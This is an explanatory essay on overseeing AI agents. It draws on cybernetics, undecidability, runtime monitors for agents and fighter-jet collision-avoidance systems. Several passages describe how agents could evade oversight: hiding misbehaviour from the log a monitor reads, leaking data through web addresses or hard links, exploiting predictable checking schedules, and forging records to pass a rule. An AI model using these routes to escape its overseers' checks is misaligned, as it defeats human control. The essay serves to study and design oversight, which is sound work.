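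Suppose a regulator has 3 responses to 12 disturbances. Under the condition, each response produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so 3 responses can bring at most 3 disturbances to that outcome. Covering all 12 disturbances therefore takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. Ashby also states the law in logarithmic form, where the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here that minimum is 3.585 − 1.585 = 2 bits, which is enough to distinguish four outcomes.

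Suppose the 12 disturbances cool a bath by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 degrees, and the heater has settings that add 2.5, 6.5 or 10.5 degrees. If the regulator chooses the nearest setting each time, the bath ends up 0.5 or 1.5 degrees above or below its target. Those four outcomes are the fewest the law allows. Three settings are enough if the bath may be off by 2 degrees. If it may be off by only 1 degree, the regulator fails for six of the 12 disturbances, and no other rule for choosing among the same settings would do better.

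An overseer who can only approve an agent's work, pause it or shut it down has three responses, and an agent can cause far more than twelve kinds of trouble. But her situation often doesn't meet the condition. If she disconnects the agent's machine before it has sent anything, a hundred different attempts to send data out all have the same outcome, because nothing leaves. Ashby covers such cases by letting each outcome appear *k* times in a column. The minimum number of outcomes then drops to 12 ÷ (3 × *k*), which is one when *k* = 4.

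One of his exercises concerns a butler who doesn't know which of three people will be tonight's guest. One drinks only sherry or wine, another only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with just the gin and sherry, because sherry suits both the first and third guests. He doesn't have to predict who will come, but he does have to recognise the guest at the door. He would have nothing to offer a fourth person who drinks only tea.

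Responses that work against everything tend to be blunt. If the engineer's essential variables include having faster tests by morning, shutting down the agent always gives her a bad outcome, so she needs finer responses to get both safety and useful work. Ashby thinks a regulator with fixed capacity has to choose how to use it, as an ecologist might decide to control virus infections and leave bacterial ones uncontrolled.

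He adds that the difficulty depends on the variety of the disturbances, not the size of the system, and that this variety is often smaller than it looks. Ten warning signs, each present or absent, can appear in 1,024 combinations if they vary independently, but in only 256 if three of them always appear together.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a stronger claim, the good regulator theorem, which states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives the strong reading, that a regulator needs enough variety and must also be, or have, a representation that preserves the system's structure.

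Conant and Ashby prove a narrower claim. They consider a system whose state *S* takes various values with fixed probabilities, a regulator that chooses an action *R* for each state, and an outcome *Z* that *S* and *R* together determine. A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same outcome occurs every time. The *simplest* optimal regulators are those that use no unnecessary randomness. Conant and Ashby prove that in these regulators *R* is a function of *S*, so the same state always gets the same action.

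To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose that one, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would be lower, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore brings each state to a single outcome. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy.

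In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. The regulator produces outcome 1 in two of them, but in the third it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always takes the action that leads to outcome 1, the entropy is zero.

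"Model" here means only that the system's state determines the regulator's action. Harwood points out that a regulator whose action never varies also qualifies, though nobody would sensibly call it a model. The definition of "good" is just as weak, and he repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good because its outcomes hardly vary. Conant and Ashby saw part of the problem, remarking that adjusting the definitions might seem to make almost any claim true, including their own title, but they believed their definition avoided this.

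John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calling theirs perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objects that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system. Even if the regulator has to work out the state from other data, he argues, the theorem shows only that it behaves as if it reconstructs the state, and it may do something quite different internally.

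Wentworth then works out when a regulator must hold a model, in a setting where information arrives in two rounds. For example, an engineer going off shift might have watched an agent all day and be able to leave her replacement only a short note. The replacement later learns which decision he faces and must use the note to make it. If only one decision could ever come up, one word might be enough. But suppose so many could come up that any difference in the engineer's beliefs about the system would change the best choice in at least one of them. Wentworth proves that the shortest note that still allows the best decisions must then encode the probability of each possible state of the system, given everything she saw, which is a model in the ordinary sense. The result requires optimal decisions, information that must be kept for later, a reason to keep as little of it as possible, and a wide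 enough range of later decisions.

Harwood's later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version for regulators that have imperfect knowledge and minimise entropy, a case Wentworth had left open. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They take this as a sign that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted set-up, and they develop the intuition behind it in a different way. A related principle holds that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, though according to *The Internal Model Principle*, every word of that statement needs clarification.

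### What has to be modelled

According to the theorem, a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Even if this applies to overseeing an AI system, the overseer doesn't have to be as complex as the AI. A function can assign a million states to two actions, and a regulator that only distinguishes two groups of states can be far simpler than the system. The theorem also concerns the best possible regulator, whereas an overseer only needs to keep outcomes within limits.

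A thermostat doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the regulator acts on the exact state of the system, but a thermostat receives only one number, after a delay. It isn't optimal either, because error control always leaves some variation, which is why Conant and Ashby call error control an inferior method. It also doesn't meet Wentworth's conditions, because it faces the same decision every time and has nothing to remember.

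Running the water bath requires measuring the temperature and knowing how the heater affects it, but not knowing why chemists put flasks in the water. Similarly, an engineer who wants the customer records to stay as they are needs a reliable way to compare them with last night's copy and a way to restore them, neither of which depends on the agent's reasons for changing them. She has to model the variables she wants to keep within limits and how her own responses affect them, which is a much smaller job than modelling the agent's choices.

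Ashby takes this nearly to its limit with a regulator he calls a "vetoer". Its only input is whether the system's present state is good or bad. If the state is good, the regulator lets the system stay there, and if it is bad, the regulator keeps the system changing until it reaches a good one. An engineer who sends back every change that breaks a test does much the same. She doesn't have to know how to write the right change or which wrong ones to expect, though she catches only the faults her tests detect. But the system may pass through many bad states during its search, so a veto is better suited to work that can be revised, such as drafts, than to actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails.

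In all these cases, the disturbances don't depend on how the regulator works. Suppose instead that somebody who has studied the thermostat wants to spoil the experiment. He tapes a hand-warmer to the thermometer, and the reading stays at 36.5°C while the water goes cold. The thermostat could cope with unlisted causes only because they all affected the thermometer through the water, whereas the hand-warmer heats the thermometer directly. An agent that had learned which log its monitor reads could do something similar by keeping signs of misbehavior out of that log.

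Against such an adversary, the overseer still doesn't see the exact state, and the probabilities are no longer fixed as the theorem assumes. Conant and Ashby allow them to drift slowly, with the regulator's rule changing to match, but an adversary can change his behaviour as soon as he has worked out the rule. So the theorem doesn't establish that the overseer must model him, and nor does the thermostat show that she needn't, because he can manipulate the variable she measures. She has to know how he could stop the reading from reflecting what it is meant to measure. That means modelling his options, if not his choices, and he could still use any option she hasn't thought of to mislead her.

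An adversary also weakens the theorem's case for regulators without randomness. Ashby notes that when disturbances and responses alternate, as between predator and prey, the problem belongs to game theory, where randomness can help. Suppose the engineer has time to check half of the agent's jobs, and a check always reveals misbehaviour. If she checks every second job, an agent that has noticed the pattern can misbehave on the others without ever being caught. If she tosses a coin for each job, she catches half of the misbehaviour on average, whichever jobs the agent chooses. An agent that misbehaves three times has a 12.5% (0.5³) chance of never being caught. Random checking doesn't require her to predict any of the agent's choices, but it gives little protection against a single act that does permanent damage, because there is a 50% chance that she won't check that job.

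A tortoise's shell protects it regardless of what an attacker has learned, as long as the attacker has to get through the shell. Golden eagles get past this defense by carrying tortoises into the air and dropping them on rocks.

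## Programs that cannot be judged in advance but can be stopped

No test of an agent's code before it runs can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. Most overseers would prefer such a test to Ashby's vetoer, which acts only after a state has turned bad. The proof that no such test exists starts from the question of whether a program will ever finish.

### The halting problem

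A program that counts down from ten and then stops *halts*, while a program that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Anyone can see this by reading them, but other short programs are much harder to judge. Consider one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one that isn't. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists and still don't know, so nobody knows whether this program halts. We may not find out by running it either, because a program that hasn't halted after a year could still halt later.

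The *halting problem* is to find a procedure that determines, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

Suppose a programmer had a program, H, that could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. She could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. When she gives Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

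In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. By *Rice's theorem*, no general procedure can decide which programs have a given property if the property concerns behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

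### Harm that depends on halting

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that reports whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, which may be as complicated as the state of the world. An overseer with this function could run only the programs it clears. To prove that nobody can write it, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which has two lines:

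1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

The first line does no harm, because T runs cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second line only if T halts, so it harms humans exactly when T halts. Anyone with the Harm function could therefore solve the halting problem for any T by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. If T searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, Harm would have to settle a question that has been open for nearly three centuries.

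To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can carry out at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also acknowledge that people handle other unsolvable problems by approximation, and say that an overseer could at best make its error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

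The theorem rules out a test that is right about both harmful and harmless programs, but it doesn't rule out one that errs only by rejecting harmless programs. For example, an overseer could reject every program containing the line "harm humans". She would wrongly reject HaltHarm when T never halts, but she would never approve a program that harms anyone by that line. Real agents, however, have no such line. They have commands for deleting files and sending messages, which are harmful on some occasions and exactly what the job requires on others, so an overseer who rejected every agent with those commands would reject most of them.

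### Particular programs

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They mainly argue that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

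Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who have much broader worries about prediction, agree that this result is weaker than it sounds. They point out that no general method can decide whether a given program behaves like a calculator, because someone could write one that adds correctly only if some other program halts. People still build reliable calculators by writing programs whose workings they can check, rather than by trying to find out whether an arbitrary program adds.

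An example from Alfonseca and colleagues also supports the reply. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A *busy beaver* is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case. Undecidability meant only that the methods must get more complicated without limit as the machines grow. However, five-state machines are extremely small, and the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the record-holder.

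Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program as a subroutine. Sevilla and Burden answer that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident. They note that language models can already simulate any Turing machine, at least with outside storage, and think that anyone who calls a system safe must show that it lacks this ability. That requirement seems too demanding. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but this is dangerous only if a harmful act depends on the result.

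The calculator is still a poor guide to modern AI. Its designers wrote every rule in it to be checkable, whereas developers train a language model and then have to find out what it does. Sevilla and Burden argue only that prediction isn't impossible in principle, and they warn that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

An overseer who can't judge HaltHarm in advance can still make it safe by letting it run and stopping it if it reaches the second line. This works for every T and I, including those nobody can analyse, and she doesn't need to know whether the program will ever reach that line.

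### A monitor with two states

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out which rules people can enforce this way. He considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work like this, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. By definition, such a monitor has information only about the steps the program has taken so far, not about what it will do next or what it might have done instead.

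Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The engineer could use a narrower version for her overnight agent, in which no message may leave after the agent has read a *private* file. To enforce it, the monitor has to remember only one fact, whether the agent has read such a file yet. It therefore needs just two states:

| Monitor's state | Agent is about to read a private file | Agent is about to send a message | Agent is about to do anything else |
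|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing private read (start) | Allow, change to "private file read" | Allow | Allow |
| Private file read | Allow | **Terminate the agent** | Allow |

Suppose the agent sends a message, reads a private file, edits some code and finishes. The monitor changes state when the agent reads the file, but it allows every step because the agent sent the message before reading anything private.

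On another night the agent reads the private file first, copies it under a new name, and tries to send a message. The monitor stops the agent at the third step, before the message goes out. It would do the same whether the agent was following its own plan, making an honest mistake, or obeying an instruction somebody had planted in a web page.

On a third night the agent reads the private file, edits some code, and tries to send the engineer the message "The tests now take nine minutes." This monitor doesn't check the content of messages, so it terminates the agent again even though this message is harmless.

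Because the monitor checks each step before the agent takes it, it can prevent even harm that becomes permanent within seconds, such as an email to a stranger. To do this, it must receive every relevant step, be able to stop the agent, and be impossible for the agent to alter. The word "send" in the rule must also cover every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, an agent with no access to email might put the private text into the address of a web page that it requests. If the rule doesn't count that as sending, the monitor stays in its second state and allows the request.

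### Rules that no such monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Such a rule applies to each run of the program separately. Any violation must show within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. The rule about private files is a safety property, because an agent that breaks it does so at a particular step and can't unsend the message later.

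"The agent eventually finishes the job" is a different kind of rule, called a *liveness property*. The agent might still finish later, however long it has been working, so there is no step at which it has definitely broken the rule. Stopping it would only guarantee that it never finishes. In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make him deliver, because he can follow the rule by doing nothing.

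A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, since an agent that must finish by eight has failed if it is still working at one minute past. But the monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. Schneider points out that a limit counted in program steps is enforceable, since a terminated program takes no more steps. Stopping the agent to meet such a limit wouldn't help the engineer much, because the tests would be as slow as before.

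Monitors also can't enforce rules about what an outsider could infer by comparing several runs. Suppose the agent has read whether the company is about to be sold, and it greets a supplier with either "Hello" or "Good morning". The supplier learns nothing if the agent picks the greeting by tossing a coin, but if the agent uses "Hello" only when there is going to be a sale, a supplier who knows its habits learns the secret. A single run in which the agent writes "Hello" before a sale looks the same in both cases. The monitor can't tell whether the greeting leaks the secret, because that depends on what the agent would have written otherwise.

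Stopping some of the runs can even create a leak. With the coin-tossing agent, all four combinations of secret and greeting can occur. If a monitor stopped the agent whenever it was about to write "Good morning" before a sale, or "Hello" when there was no sale, every greeting it still wrote would reveal the secret. Removing runs can't break a safety property. In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the one they want. For example, a ban on all messages after the agent has read the secret would prevent this leak but also block harmless messages like the one about the tests.

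Terminating a program is a crude response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one, or do both. Such a monitor could discard the agent's message and let the agent continue with the tests. If the agent had locked a shared file and failed to release it, the monitor could insert the release.

Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any of their rules by blocking everything. Editing extends what a monitor can do, but the monitor can insert only actions it can produce. For example, it can release a lock, but it can't supply a password it doesn't have or the faster tests the agent failed to write.

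### Harm made of permitted steps

A monitor of this kind does not have to predict what the agent will do, but someone has to write its rule in advance, in terms of steps the monitor can observe. Writing the rule is hardest when the harm consists of many steps that are each permitted.

Suppose an agent may send customer records to a support contractor, one at a time, and it sends all 40,000 in one night. A rule that checks each message separately would allow all of them. A rule that allows at most 50 records a night would stop the agent at the 51st, and the monitor needs only a counter to enforce it. So a monitor can deal with harm that builds up gradually if somebody thought to count the right thing. This monitor would not stop the agent from putting all the records in a spreadsheet and sharing a link to it.

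In other cases there is nothing obvious to count. If the agent speeds up the tests by removing their checks, it edits only files that the engineer asked it to edit, so a rule about files and messages can't distinguish this from the work she wanted.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on recorded attacks. One collection, STAC, contains 483 chains of actions that look harmless individually but end in a harmful one. Another, AgentDojo, contains attacks in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something or paying someone. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless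 runs.

Most of this imprecision comes from the recordings. A monitor can use only the parts of an agent's history that somebody has recorded, and these recordings almost never contain an approval. The rules therefore flag nearly every risky type of action, and a list of keywords would have worked as well.

More specific rules caused fewer false alarms. In one pair of runs, the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run the money goes to a supplier from the account's history, and in the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The payment alone doesn't distinguish the two runs, but a rule that allows payments only to known recipients does. Compared with the general rule about payments, this rule reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2%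 to 70.0%.

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule by adding one line, written to look like an account record, to the text the agent had read. In 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged, the attacker now counted as a known recipient and the payment went through unflagged. The attack worked because the rule relied on a history that an attacker could write into. When the researchers changed the rule to accept only records returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made, the attack failed in every case they tested. All these results come from replayed recordings, so they don't show how an agent would adapt once a monitor started blocking it.

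### Monitors for language-model agents

Other researchers have put monitors into running agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing the monitors' rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a bank transfer and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the monitor asks the user. Other rules can stop the agent, make it take a prescribed action, or have the language model re-examine its own plan.

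In their tests, these rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by agents doing physical tasks such as cooking. They also kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested. Checking the rules took only milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model o1 write the rules. For the physical tasks, 95.56% of what its rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. For the cars, the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. So a monitor that enforces its rules perfectly can still miss hazards that the rules don't cover.

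In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) use a language model to translate an organisation's existing written policies and descriptions of the agent's tools into formal rules. A critic checks the translation. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. The method saves a lot of work, but it can't add rules for dangers that the policy's writers never thought of.

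The same caution applies to the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which restricts the language model as it generates each action so that it can't produce one that breaks a rule. Its developers report 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. But conformance means obeying the written rules, and a perfect score is no evidence about harms that neither the rules nor the benchmarks cover.

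Observing an agent's steps is a separate difficulty, because the agent can run a script whose effects are hard to work out from its text, as with HaltHarm. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need to work them out. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network requests, and records what the command does. If the rules permit all of it, the system applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards the copy.

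The system also labels each file by how sensitive its contents are, and copying data also copies its label. For example, the monitor allows an agent to upload a harmless report. It also allows the agent to copy a confidential inventory over the report, but the report now has the inventory's label. When the agent runs the same upload command again, the monitor blocks it. The monitor still blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files.

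Sistla and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. The monitor blocked all 344 attacks that were within its scope, and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given the written policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

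The perfect score doesn't cover the hardest cases. The scope excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which the system can block outright but whose effects it doesn't yet model in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about where data goes, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect their content. They also refined their policy on benchmark runs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new work. Even at 4.7%, if one run in a thousand is an attack, the monitor will block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stops.

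Schneider's warning about hidden ways of sending also proved right. Sistla and colleagues told an AI agent to get past the monitor, and it succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file a second name. After they repaired the gaps, the agent's success rate on their ten tasks fell to zero.

These monitors all wait until the agent attempts a forbidden step, but *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that predicts unsafe behavior. People must still define in advance which states are unsafe. The system then learns how likely the agent is to move from each state to each other one. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the agent's chance of reaching an unsafe state and bases its interventions on that probability. This could warn the overseer earlier, which matters if she can't stop the last step in time, but the estimate is only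 as accurate as the learned probabilities.

Another advantage of a monitor that follows fixed rules is that people can prove things about it. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy of 24 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven guarantees about it. One is that an agent that starts without secret data can never bring any into its working memory through a permitted sequence of actions, however long. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the proof is about a particular set of rules written in a checkable form. They didn't have to prove anything about the agent, so the guarantee also covers agents that nobody can predict. The guarantee depends on the system recording the agent's actions correctly and on somebody having labelled the right files. If nobody marks the customer list as sensitive, the agent can publish it without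 breaking a rule.

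## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Schneider's monitors stop a program just before the step that would break a rule. A diving aircraft can't be saved in the last moment before impact, so a guard has to act while the aircraft still has room to pull out. Someone therefore has to work out how much room that takes.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in his F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The turn became a dive that took him from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover but couldn't move the student's controls. At about the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up,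 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### When the system takes over

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight with a stored map of terrain heights, according to The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. As long as that path clears the terrain by a set margin, the pilot can dive as steeply as needed.

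Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing and the calculated path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* explains that the pilot can end the recovery at any time.

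The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious but more debatable when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up.

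### Working out the height

An aircraft flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive descends at 250 × sin 30° = 125 m/s. If one second passes before the pull-up takes effect, the aircraft loses 125 m.

The pull-up then bends the path from 30 degrees down to level. About 1 g of the 5 g pull only counters gravity, which leaves roughly 4 g to turn the aircraft along an arc:

radius of the arc = 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,594 m

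height lost in the arc = 1,594 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 214 m

The total is 125 + 214 = 339 m. A guard that acts at exactly 339 m above flat ground will just scrape it, so it must act somewhat higher. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the same calculation gives about 1,014 m. (The real system uses a much better model of the aircraft, and the ground is rarely flat.)

This is consequence prediction. It uses the aircraft's speed and direction, the height of the terrain and the limits of the recovery to predict what would happen if the autopilot pulled up now. It doesn't model the pilot's next move, so the result is 339 m whether the pilot has fainted, has mistaken up for down in cloud, or is busy with a radio. The designers didn't need a complete list of reasons why people fly into the ground, because the recovery would be the same even for a reason nobody had thought of.

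They did need to be right about the aircraft and the map. The system also protects only against hitting the ground. It has no information about other aircraft, so the Air Force developed a separate system for collisions in the air, with nine possible manoeuvres instead of one. The two systems can conflict, since the best way to avoid another aircraft may be to dive towards a hill. Hobbs and colleagues describe a combined version that accounts for both dangers before choosing a manoeuvre, at a large increase in cost and development time.

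### The price of acting early

Safety alone would favour a generous margin. In the example, each extra second of warning adds 125 m to the takeover height, so a guard that acted four seconds early would take over at 839 m, when many pilots would have been about to pull out themselves. Fighter pilots sometimes have to fly low and dive steeply, and a guard that interrupts them is a nuisance.

To decide how late the system should take over, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the researchers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the designers aimed for between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds,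 which is too short for a pilot to recover unaided. The first pilot the system saved was awake enough to help, and he pulled 7 g and levelled out at 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

The designers did need to know when alert pilots usually pull out, which is a statistical fact about pilots in general. If they had estimated this point too early, the system would have annoyed pilots more often but still kept them from hitting the ground.

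Annoyance can still lead to deaths, though, if it makes pilots switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough to make them do so. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. It also doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it relies on has failed. For example, if the navigation unit gave a false reading of which way was up, an automatic recovery could pull the aircraft into the ground.

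These exceptions leave gaps in the system's protection. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a working F-16 flies into terrain, a type that accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Holloman Air Force Base, April 2026) described the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

### The Simplex architecture

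Auto GCAS is one case of a more general design called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the work and may be too complicated for anybody to verify (here, the pilot)
- a trusted controller, which is simple and safe (here, the roll and pull-up)
- a set of *recoverable states*, from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe
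- a switching rule, which hands over to the trusted controller before the system leaves that set.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller flies the aircraft efficiently, while a second controller, based on the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

A state can be harmless now but unrecoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

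For a car that brakes at 8 m/s², the stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in m/s divided by 16. At 38 m/s it needs about 90 m, so it is in a recoverable state if the wall is 100 m away. Suppose the untrusted controller then commands the car to hold this speed for another half-second. The car would travel 19 m in that time, leaving 81 m, which is not enough to stop. The switching rule therefore blocks the command and brakes at once, and the car stops about 10 m short of the wall.

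A short proof shows that this works. The system starts in a recoverable state. The rule allows a command only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over and, by definition, keeps the system recoverable. The system therefore always stays recoverable, whatever commands the untrusted controller issues. The proof doesn't require examining that controller, and replacing it with a more capable one doesn't make the proof harder.

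The difficulty shifts to the other parts of the system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the switching rule run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof applies to a mathematical model. If the brakes are wet and the car slows at only 6 m/s², it needs 120 m to stop, so it was never recoverable. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst braking they consider possible, which makes the guard intervene earlier.

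The fallback also has to end in a state the system can stay in. An aeroplane can't stop and wait as a car can, so its fallback might end with it circling safely while somebody decides what to do next.

Later versions relax the requirement for a trusted fallback. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback controller's plans while the system runs instead of proving the controller safe in advance. The controller keeps proposing complete escape plans, and a program checks each one before the system relies on it. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, this method kept groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still needs an accurate model of how an F-16 moves.

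### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has also had neural networks fly a real fighter, the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in the first half of December 2022, according to AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). The agents came from several teams. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, noted that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong.

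Earlier AI agents had won all five of their simulated dogfights against human pilots, but their developers hadn't yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). In September 2023, the AI-flown X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres before trying nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that there were 21 test flights in all and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

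Here the trusted fallback was a person. A pilot can respond to problems no engineer wrote down, but people react slowly. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second.

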